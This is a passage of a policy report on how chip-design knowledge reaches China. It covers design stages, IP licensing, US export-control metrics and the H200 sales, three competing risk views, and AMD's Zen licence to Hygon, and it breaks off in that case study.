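# Technology Transfer to China Through Existing Chip Designs

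## What a chip design consists of and how it is licensed

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon containing a circuit of up to tens of billions of tiny switches called transistors. Most advanced chips are the work of several companies. One company designs the chip, and another, called a foundry, manufactures it. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China. Other companies sell the design software, the factory machines and ready-made blocks of the design.

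Chinese companies have long dealt with all of them, and not only to buy finished chips. They have licensed foreign designs, sent engineers to suppliers' courses, formed joint ventures and studied chips bought on the open market. In 2014 China's government adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), American rules before 2018 let US firms sell a range of products and services in China. These sales earned the firms revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

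Much of the technology transfer to China through existing chip designs took place before the current US export controls, and a rule aimed at the next generation of chips may do nothing about design files that a Chinese company already has. How much that matters depends on what the files contain. A chip design combines different kinds of knowledge, held by different companies, and only some of it is visible in the finished product.

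### From instruction set to package

A company that wants to make a server processor first has to choose an instruction set, which is the list of basic commands the processor can carry out (such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory) and the pattern of ones and zeros that stands for each. Most programs reach users already translated into a particular instruction set, so the choice determines which software the processor can run. Intel and AMD control x86, the usual instruction set in PCs and servers, and the British company Arm owns the one in nearly all phones. Owners publish their instruction sets in manuals thousands of pages long for programmers, so nobody has to take a chip apart to learn one. The owners sell permission to build a processor that follows the manual.

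The microarchitecture is the plan by which a processor carries out those commands, including how many it works on at once, how it predicts which will come next, and how much cache memory it has. Because of it, one processor can be several times faster than another with the same instruction set. The design team holds this knowledge in internal specifications, in simulators that predict how each variant would perform, and in the engineers' memory of what they tried. An outsider can recover a fair part of it. Makers publish block diagrams and tuning guides, a photograph of the bare silicon shows the number of cores and the size of the memory blocks, and carefully timed test programs reveal more. But an outsider can't learn from the silicon which variants the team rejected or why.

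Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level code, or RTL, specifying in a language such as Verilog what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the clock. CSIS's *Strategic Importance of Continued U.S. Leadership in Chip Design*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says designers simulate the circuit at this stage until it meets its specification. They therefore build up a large body of tests alongside the code. RTL is probably the most useful form for anyone who wants to learn from a design or change it, because it has names, comments and a division into modules, and it can be used for more than one factory. The team that wrote the RTL has it, as do any licensees who received it. A buyer of the finished chip cannot recover it, because the names, the comments and most of the structure disappear in the next step.

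In that step, electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires that join them. The netlist is complete but hard to follow, like a compiled program. The designer normally keeps it, but reverse engineering, working out how a chip is designed or made by taking it apart and imaging it, can in principle recover a netlist from the finished product. This is practical for a small block but takes enormous labour for a whole processor with billions of transistors, and the analyst would still have to guess what each group of gates is for.

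Next, the software places every gate on the silicon and routes the wires between them, with engineers guiding it. The result is the layout, the geometric pattern of each layer of the chip. The designer sends it to the foundry as a file, so both companies have it. Every chip sold also contains the pattern, so a buyer can recover the layout more directly than any other form of the design. The layout is also the least portable form, because it is drawn to the design rules of one manufacturing process at one foundry. A company that wants to move to another process has to repeat the placement and routing, starting from the RTL or the netlist.

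Manufacturing takes many hundreds of steps in which the foundry deposits thin films, prints patterns on them with light and etches away the unwanted material. Process know-how consists of the recipes, settings and experience needed to do this with few defects. The foundry's engineers hold most of it and the equipment makers hold some, in recipe files, records of past failures and working habits. An analyst who cuts through a chip and examines it with an electron microscope can measure the transistors and identify the materials, but can't recover the temperatures, the gas flows or the many corrections that raised the share of working chips.

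Packaging comes last. An ordinary package mounts one piece of silicon, called a die, on a base with electrical contacts. Advanced packaging joins several pieces so closely that they work as one chip, and manufacturers use it to place fast memory beside AI processors. Foundries and specialist assembly companies hold the knowledge of how to do this. A cross-section again shows how the pieces are arranged, but not the manufacturer's settings that make the bonds reliable. Packaging is particularly relevant to export policy because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it may allow a company to get around limits on newer chips by grouping several older-generation ones.

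### Licences, fees and training

Few companies write all of this themselves, mainly because of the cost. CSIS estimates that developing a chip costs about $223 million for a 7-nanometre process and $650 million for the newer 3-nanometre process. A leading processor takes a skilled company several years' worth of working hours, and fitting it into a larger chip takes several more. A company can avoid much of this cost and work by licensing design IP, also called an IP core, which is a ready-made block of chip design such as a processor core. Suppliers include Arm and Imagination, a British company known for graphics.

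The most common arrangement is a licence to use a finished core. The supplier may deliver the core as RTL, which the customer can run through its own EDA tools for the foundry of its choice, or as a finished layout for one process. The contract usually lets the customer adjust settings such as the amount of memory but forbids changes to the core's internal design. Suppliers can also scramble or encrypt the code. How much a customer can learn about the design therefore depends at least as much on the form of delivery as on the contract's wording.

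An architecture licence lets a company design its own processor on another company's architecture, as Apple and Qualcomm do with Arm's. The licensee gets the specification and tests to check that its processor behaves correctly, but no core, so it has to supply the microarchitecture and RTL itself. It learns less directly than it would from a licensed core and has to do far more of the work. A company that succeeds has a capable design team of its own by then.

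RISC-V, an instruction set that originated at the University of California, Berkeley, can be used without such permission. CSIS calls it an open-source chip design that may ease the financial burden on designers, though strictly the open part is the instruction set. A company that adopts RISC-V pays no one for the right to build a processor, but it still has to write a core, license one from a supplier or use one that others have given away.

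Some licences cover a single chip or a single generation of a design, some run for a number of years, and some are perpetual. A perpetual licence generally covers only the version delivered, and later versions need a new agreement. Its holder can keep making and revising chips, but it will fall behind competitors with newer designs unless its own engineers can improve the old one. Whether they can depends on what they received and what they learned from it.

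Customers usually pay in two parts, which CSIS describes as an upfront fee for the design and then royalties once products containing it ship. The royalties are typically a percentage of the chip's price or a fixed sum per chip. Because the supplier earns royalties only if the customer's chip works and sells, it has good reason to teach and support the customer. This support includes manuals, scripts for the design software, test suites, training courses and engineers who answer questions, sometimes at the customer's offices.

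This support is hard to measure and could well matter more than the files. RTL describes what a circuit does, but an engineer from the supplier can explain why it was designed that way and what went wrong in earlier attempts. It is also easier to cut off support than to recover a design. After the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, Synopsys, a leading American EDA company, confirmed that it had stopped sending Huawei software updates and design IP, according to Khan (2020) in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Huawei kept whatever it had already received.

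### Patents, copyright, layout rights and trade secrets

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention, normally for 20 years from the application and only in the country that grants it. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce it. The patent office publishes the description, usually after 18 months, so an engineer in Shanghai can lawfully read every US patent on processor design. If the owner holds only a US patent, a Chinese company may build the invention in China but may not sell the resulting chip in the United States.

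Copyright protects the wording of RTL code and manuals for decades, but not the ideas in them, so it doesn't stop a team from writing its own code for a circuit with the same function. Layout rights are narrower. The United States created them in 1984 and China in 2001, and in both countries they last ten years and forbid copying the pattern of a chip. American law expressly allows a competitor to reproduce a layout to study it, and to use what it learns in an original layout of its own.

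A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection requires no registration and lasts until the secret gets out. Under US law, working out the secret from a lawfully bought product is not theft.

Companies tend to patent what a buyer could find in the finished chip and keep the rest as trade secrets. If a rival with a microscope would discover a circuit or package structure anyway, the inventor loses little by publishing it in a patent and gains an exclusive right. Furnace settings and RTL code are safer unpublished. Published patents therefore tend to leave out much of what a newcomer would most need, and a company that read all of them could still be unable to make a competitive chip.

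The owner of a stolen trade secret can sue, but a court cannot make the information secret again. Governments sometimes intervene too. In 2018, Khan recounts, the US government cut off the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of secrets worth billions of dollars from the American company Micron. Engineers from the equipment suppliers left Jinhua's new $6 billion plant, and the company halted operations in 2019. A US judge acquitted it of the criminal charges in 2024.

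### US controls and how they measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on chips. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations, and an Entity List of foreign organisations to which most exports need a licence. Licensing officers used to approve most applications for China. In October 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips for AI and supercomputing, and equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors, responded with slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market. In 2023 BIS restricted these too by judging chips on their total processing performance (TPP) and their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon.

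The United States has since loosened some controls and tightened others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of those to American customers. In November 2026 the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for supplying data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

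TPP is the number of operations that a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The legal text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), writes it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because data sheets count each such step as two operations, so in practice one takes the speed on the data sheet and multiplies by the bit length. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Many chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the length gives them the same score either way.

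Nvidia's (2023) H200 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. According to a footnote, this is "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. BIS counts operations without the shortcut, so the figure has to be halved to 1,979 trillion, the speed also given in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The TPP is then 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Without halving, it would be 31,664, which cannot be what BIS means, since the January 2026 rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and gives the H200 as an example.

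The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, and both give a TPP of 2,368. The performance densities below assume that the H20 has the same die area as the H100, the chip Nvidia derived it from, which is 814 square millimetres.

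| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| TPP as a share of the 4,800 threshold | 49% | 330% |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The H20 also falls outside a lower tier of the rule, which covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. It misses the first pair of limits by 32 points of TPP and the second by about 0.3 of density, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. BIS still required a licence for it in 2025, and that August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. TPP is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out memory, which often limits how fast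 a chip can run a finished AI model. The H200 leads the H20 by only a fifth on memory.

### Computing power and knowledge

RTL code performs no operations, so it has no TPP. BIS covers it under separate entries for software and for "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The rules for a chip and its design can differ widely. When Khan surveyed them in 2020, exporters could send ordinary processors to most Chinese buyers without a licence, but needed one for the related technical data. AMD could send a controlled processor design to Taiwan for manufacture, and the finished chips did not fall under US control when shipped on to China just because their design was American. But showing controlled data to a Chinese engineer in California counted as an export. BIS has since tightened the rules for advanced chips, but it still treats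 products and technology separately.

The buyer of a chip gets a fixed amount of computing power, uses it for some years and has to buy more chips to get more, so a government can set a numerical limit. The November 2026 rule sets one for remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12,000,000 at one data centre or a linked group, equivalent to about 758 H200s.

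A company that receives a chip design can reuse the knowledge in it. A foundry can make as many chips from the design files as it has capacity for, and engineers who study the files can apply what they learn to later designs that the original supplier never sees. Transferring designs and selling finished chips overlap somewhat, because a buyer can image a chip's layout, and a design produces no computing power until someone manufactures it. But a government that later decides to restrict transfers can stop the next shipment of chips, whereas with a design already transferred, it can usually stop at most the next version and the help that would have come with it.

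## Three views of where the risk lies

A government can't recall a chip design once it has been shared, and how serious that is depends on what the government feared. American officials, analysts and companies broadly take three positions. On the computing-power view, the danger grows with the amount of computing China obtains, so the newest and most powerful chips matter most. On the knowledge view, what Chinese engineers have already learned outlasts any shipment of chips and may matter more. On the backfire view, withholding technology is the bigger mistake, because it costs American firms money and pushes Chinese companies to replace them sooner.

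Almost all of the public debate since 2022 has been about finished chips, and few participants have extended their arguments to designs.

### The computing-power view

The case for measuring risk by computing power runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the amount keeps growing.
2. China is level with the United States, or ahead, in most of the other things that AI needs.
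3. American and allied companies can produce far more computing power than Chinese ones.
4. American sales therefore largely determine how far Chinese AI developers can go, and governments should first restrict whatever adds the most computing power.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire argues for all four. By his figures, the computing power used to train a leading AI model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. He thinks China matches or beats the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving hardware as the only American advantage. Comparing the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, he found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

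In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) adds that the advantage compounds because more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in revenue to spend on more research and chips. Much of the benefit comes before any product exists. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used most of its computing power for research.

People who accept this reasoning still have to decide which uses of computing power to count. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND discussed this in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a 2025 podcast about the H20, a chip that is poor at training AI models but good at running them. Heim said the H20 became more important after its release because newer models "think" at length before answering, which takes more computing power. A control aimed only at training would not have covered this use.

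The computing-power view is fairly reassuring about existing designs, because a design adds no computing power until a foundry makes chips from it. Chinese foundries are well behind TSMC, so on this view an old design is a worry mainly if a company could have it made abroad. One large sale of finished chips could be far more alarming.

### Older chips and the fixed interval

In December 2025 the United States had to decide whether to sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Nvidia's latest. People who measure risk by computing power disagreed about the sale.

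*The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, reported the White House's case from people familiar with it. Officials expected the number of H200s to be too low to threaten American cloud companies. The chips were a generation old, and Chinese firms using them would keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, rather than for Huawei's chips. The administration planned to keep issuing licences so that approved buyers stayed about 18 months behind the best available chips, "hooked" on American technology and less inclined to develop their own. The historian Chris Miller recalled on ChinaTalk that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier talked of getting China addicted to American AI technology.

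The idea of keeping a rival a fixed interval behind is older than AI chips. In a passage Albergotti quotes, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that the United States managed technology exports for decades on a "Sliding Scale". It kept the most advanced technology for itself and sold less advanced technology abroad, so that other countries had less reason to create alternatives and American firms had revenue for research.

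The policy's 18-month interval sets the age of the chips but does not limit the buyer's total computing power. At the growth rate McGuire gives, the computing power behind a leading model rises about 8.6 times in 18 months, so a buyer that far behind in total computing power would be at a severe disadvantage. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. An older chip can also be better in some respects. McGuire points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design that President Trump had declined to sell to China.

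Keeping Chinese buyers 18 months behind also requires approving newer chips as time passes. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security contains no schedule for doing so. It offers case-by-case review only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out, and it limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second in addition to limiting TPP. Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, so it was 21 months old when Trump announced his decision and 32 months old by November 2026. The gap will widen every month unless officials rewrite the rule.

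Opponents of expanding sales started from the same concern about computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than Chinese companies could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* also opposed expanding sales and rejected the argument that sales are harmless so long as Nvidia makes better chips for Americans. Phillips-Robins reports that Rush Doshi, a former China specialist on the National Security Council, called the choice "possibly decisive in the AI race".

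Executives at American AI companies had a more commercial worry. They told Albergotti that Chinese firms might put H200s in data centres around the world and undercut American companies on price. McGuire made a similar argument, and noted that he had found no evidence of any large Chinese-owned AI data centre outside China at the time.

Much of this quarrel was about quantity. White House officials defended a sale too small to matter, while McGuire attacked a sale of three million chips, and both could have been right about the policy they had in mind. Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the model. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would buy more than two million in a year if it could. That would cut the American lead in installed AI computing power from over tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple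 of hundred thousand would leave a large American lead, and many of them would only replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad. Heim had made much the same argument about the H20.

### What became of the H200 sales

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff when the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enters the United States on its way to China. The January rule fits this route because it eases review only for exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

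Besides the cap on volume and the independent testing, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that American customers need, and to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The independent laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's under secretary, said in its announcement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to the White House's reasoning about dependence.

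On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licensing records public. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, so the total by November may have been higher.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
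| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 (H200) | about 600,000 |
| Reached several large Chinese internet companies (H200) | about 10,000 each |

The US approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about 26% of the chips that companies requested. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon considers all four Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approvals. McGuire told Reuters that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, but that figure is their share of approvals, not shipments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips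 for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after they had received their licences.

Deliveries were much slower. In May 2026 Reuters knew of about ten approved buyers and no shipments, and in July Kessler told the committee there had been "very few". On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story, says she gave no reason. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, came closest to giving one when he said national security was causing major changes in the company's market, according to Deccan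 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Beijing had already been withholding approval for large-scale imports, which is why some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Most of them were probably not in the quarter's $2.4 billion sales figure, because if Nvidia had sold them all, that would work out to $4,000 a chip, far too little for an H200.

The White House expected American chips to draw Chinese buyers away from Huawei, but the policy never got a proper test because the Chinese government restricted purchases from Nvidia. Some officials found early signs of these restrictions encouraging, reasoning that Beijing would hardly limit H200s unless it feared they would weaken demand for Chinese chips. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. After most of a year of restrictions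 on the H200 as well, this seems less likely to be the whole explanation, though Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell. China received much less computing power than the policy's opponents had feared, and the dependence the White House wanted can't have developed very far.

### The knowledge view

None of this would reassure someone whose main concern is what Chinese engineers already know. Their case has different premises:

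1. A company that has learned to design or package a chip keeps that ability when the licence or the supplier's help ends.
2. Its engineers can build on what they know and take it to other projects and employers.
3. Knowledge that seemed unimportant when a supplier passed it on may gain strategic value later.
4. A rule on future chips does not reach it.
5. So a government that watches only the newest chips will miss a lasting part of the transfer, and should also look at old licences and at what their holders are doing with them.

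Few people make this whole argument about chip designs, but parts of it have a long history. In 1976, when the rival was the Soviet Union, a Pentagon advisory panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the government to concentrate export controls on design and manufacturing know-how and worry less about most products. The panel thought that a supplier passes on the most when it teaches, for instance in a joint venture or under a licence that includes training, and much less when it just sells a product. Its advice covered future transfers and offered no way to recover knowledge already passed on.

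The Congressional Research Service's remarks on the rules before 2018 and on advanced packaging support two of the premises. If grouping older chips does get around the limits on newer ones, later controls have made old knowledge of packaging more valuable. But the service does not rank this risk above the sale of new chips. In 2018 Congress told the executive branch to control "foundational" as well as "emerging" technologies, which at least left open the possibility that technology already in use could matter.

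BIS has adopted part of this argument. It presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer it hasn't approved belongs to the main class of controlled AI chips, unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These restrictions on manufacturers limit what a Chinese designer can do with its knowledge. The rule's data-centre provision also covers some chips that left the United States earlier, if their owners start using them to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Neither measure takes back what engineers already know or ends a permanent licence such as the one AMD gave the Chinese packaging company Tongfu.

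The claim about later strategic value is the least certain part of the case and probably the most important. In Heim's account, new AI methods made the H20 more useful than its designers or the regulators had expected, though this is an example of a chip rather than a design. Designs may offer another example, because SMIC's most advanced process is at 7 nanometres, a class that Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020. Chinese engineers who learned to design for such a process may therefore get more from their experience today than from files for the newest chips, which no Chinese foundry could make.

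There are also good reasons to doubt this argument. Knowledge has no unit of measurement comparable to TPP for computing power, so it is easy to exaggerate how much engineers learned from a licence. Skills go out of date, and engineers can also learn from published work, university courses and their own mistakes. The argument is also less useful for policy than it first appears. It gives governments a reason to be cautious about new licences, but they have few ways to act on past transfers.

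### The backfire view

People who think that restrictions do more harm than good begin with the market:

1. China is a large customer, and its spending helps pay for American research.
2. Chinese companies that can't buy American technology look for a Chinese substitute, with their government's support.
3. The makers of that substitute gain the revenue and experience they need to improve it.
4. Restrictions therefore end up weakening American firms, strengthening their Chinese rivals and leaving Washington with nothing useful to withhold.

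Nvidia has made this case most prominently. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive until that November, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A spokesman had told Albergotti that export controls helped foreign competitors, cost American taxpayers tens of billions of dollars and reduced American influence. Nvidia has an obvious interest, but the revenue at stake is substantial. McGuire, who opposes the sales, says that China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue before the controls.

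Others without Nvidia's stake in the sales have reached similar conclusions. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argued that the United States was speeding up China's rise. Thompson wrote that the controls hurt Nvidia without stopping Huawei from building systems that can train AI models, and gave everyone in China a reason to remove America's leverage. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort to become independent of Western chips as a more important response to the controls than smuggling. An article in Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design their products for Chinese ones. That would be hard to reverse, since software and engineers' habits would also adapt to Chinese chips.

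Only some of these authors argue for more sales to China, though. ITIF would keep the allied controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, which it considers a far more effective way to slow China than broad restrictions on chips. The think tank Brookings believes American firms have already lost China's AI chip market, and mainly warns against extending the controls to third countries or excluding Chinese AI models and memory chips.

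Critics have raised two objections to the argument. Phillips-Robins notes that China's drive for self-reliance long predates the restrictions on AI chips, and that its government had already signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products. If Beijing wants a domestic industry in any case, selling chips to China may not slow that industry's growth much. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because export controls cut the company off from TSMC. Allen thinks Nvidia has benefited from this.

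Huang's market share figures are inconclusive. He has said that Nvidia's share in China fell from 95% to 50%, but Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, objected that the market may have shrunk at the same time, so half of it need not mean large sales for Huawei. The two sides also often discuss different periods. McGuire's comparison covers the years to 2027, when Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Thompson and the others are mostly concerned with what happens after Chinese firms have had time to catch up.

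The claim about lost income is probably weaker for designs than for chips, because licence fees and royalties come to much less than the price of finished AI processors, so American firms have less revenue to lose. The claim about substitution could well be stronger, since a licensed core may be easier to replace than an H200. A customer that loses access to one can use RISC-V, buy from a supplier in another country or write its own core, perhaps with engineers who learned from the old one.

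### How far the views are compatible

The three views are largely compatible. A large sale of H200s might be the greater danger over the next two years, and a trained design team the greater danger over the next ten. One can also believe both that engineers keep what they learn and that restrictions encourage them to use it. These two effects may reinforce each other, since a company that has learned from a foreign licence is better placed to replace its supplier once that supplier cuts it off.

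The three views also partly overlap on policy. ITIF opposes broad chip controls and McGuire defends them, but both value the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Phillips-Robins argues that if the administration wants Nvidia to take customers from Chinese chipmakers, it should also tighten restrictions on selling equipment to those chipmakers. Someone worried about old designs has reason to agree, because a Chinese company can't get as much out of those designs without good equipment.

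The three views conflict most over licence renewals, such as a Chinese company's request to renew its licence for a processor core a few years behind the best. A supporter of the computing-power view would ask how many chips the company could make and how fast they would be, and might well approve. A supporter of the knowledge view would worry mainly about the training the supplier provides and the readable code, even if the chip is slow. A supporter of the backfire view would want to keep the company as a paying customer and would fear that a refusal would make it a competitor. Choosing between these views requires answers to five questions.

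The best evidence of what licensees learned is what they did afterwards. If the same engineers went on to design better processors without the supplier's help, that would support the knowledge view, particularly if comparable Chinese teams without a licence did worse. If they kept selling the old core with minor changes, the transfer mattered mainly for the chips it produced, and counting computing power would be enough. If a licensee gave up its own projects and kept coming back for new versions, that would support those who want to keep China dependent.

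**What does a finished chip reveal?** The plan to sell older chips assumes that the buyer gets computing power and little else. Documented cases of a company imaging a foreign chip and using what it found to make a competitive product would undermine this assumption. They would be a particular problem for people who hope that sales discourage Chinese alternatives. If analysts can recover only the arrangement of the parts, officials can keep treating chip sales and design transfer as largely separate problems.

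Comparing chips by different designers on the same process would help show how much a design is worth without manufacturing know-how. Large differences in performance would mean that design skill can make up for some of China's weakness in manufacturing, as the knowledge view implies. If nearly every chip from a Chinese foundry has the same limits on speed and output, the computing-power view is the better guide and equipment deserves most of the attention. Fast improvement in manufacturing after a cut-off would support the warning about substitution.

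An old transfer is less worrying if the government can still legally stop the updates, engineering help and access to foreign foundries that keep it useful. If the licensee can carry on for years without them, the original decision to license is close to final, and officials should have taken more care over it. If the government refuses a transfer that suppliers outside American jurisdiction also offer, an American company loses the sale and China is barely affected, as opponents of the controls predict.

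**Does withholding designs backfire?** Growth in China's chip industry isn't enough to show that it does, because the government had already adopted a plan to build one by 2014. Stronger evidence would be that Chinese substitutes improved faster in the products the United States restricted than in those it didn't, and that customers kept using them once they could buy American again. The H200 might have provided such a test, but Beijing restricted imports before most customers could choose. If substitutes stayed poor for many years and their users fell behind, that would support withholding more.

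## What AMD's processor licence gave Hygon

In February 2016 the American chip designer AMD agreed to help a Chinese company, now called Hygon, make server processors from a design that AMD had not yet brought to market. Hygon's largest shareholder, Sugon, is a state-backed supercomputer maker that also supplied the Chinese military. AMD's help ended in 2019, and Hygon has since announced several more generations of processor, so its history is probably the best available test of what engineers learn from a licence.

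### The fee and the two joint ventures

According to AMD's annual report for 2016 (Form *10-K*), the company licensed "certain of its intellectual property" for about $293 million plus a royalty on sales. The fee was due as the work reached agreed milestones. AMD contributed patents and promised engineering and technical support, while the Chinese partner paid the running costs.

AMD needed the money from the licence. It announced the deal alongside a 19% fall in quarterly revenue and was to receive $52 million at once (Howse, 2016, *AMD Reports Q1 FY 2016 Results*). Three years later, in early 2019, $60 million of licence income turned what would have been a $22 million operating loss into a $38 million profit (AMD, 2020).

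The yearly payments to AMD listed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* total $286 million between 2016 and March 2019. Some of that may be royalties, but if most of it was the milestone fee, AMD had already delivered nearly everything it had promised when the US government intervened in June 2019.

Hygon, which was applying to list its shares in Shanghai in early 2022, gives a larger total for the licence fees. Its *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告* (2022), a reply to the stock exchange's questions, puts them at $380 million. That total includes graphics technology as well as processors, which may explain the extra $87 million. The graphics technology got little attention in Washington, although graphics chips are the usual starting point for AI accelerators.

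AMD and Hygon set up two companies to carry out the agreement. AMD owns 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC), which holds the processor licence and has the chips manufactured. AMD also owns 30% of a design company in Chengdu, which develops the products and sells them to customers. HMC may sell only to the design company.

The usual explanation for this arrangement is that Intel owns many of the patents on the x86 instruction set, so AMD could not simply license x86 to a Chinese company. AMD uses those patents under a 2009 cross-licence with Intel, which covers AMD's majority-owned subsidiaries but doesn't allow AMD to license Intel's patents to anyone else. Because AMD owned 51% of HMC, HMC could count as a subsidiary. Once a licensed company has sold a chip, the buyer can normally resell it without a patent licence, so AMD could leave the design company under Chinese control.

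AMD owned 51% of HMC, but it told its investors that it had no unilateral power over manufacturing, product development or marketing at either venture. Hygon says it provided all of HMC's working capital, and that the accounts and budgets needed approval from three-quarters of the directors. AMD could probably block decisions but would have struggled to impose its own.

### What AMD handed over and what it kept

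AMD transferred the design of Zen, the microarchitecture behind its Epyc server processors. *Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the ‘Keys to the Kingdom’* (O’Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that AMD withheld the encryption circuits. Removing them meant that AMD did not have to apply for an export licence. The processor licence did not cover later designs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Tom's Hardware in 2019 that AMD was not licensing anything further to the venture, so Hygon would not get Zen 2, the successor AMD was about to release.

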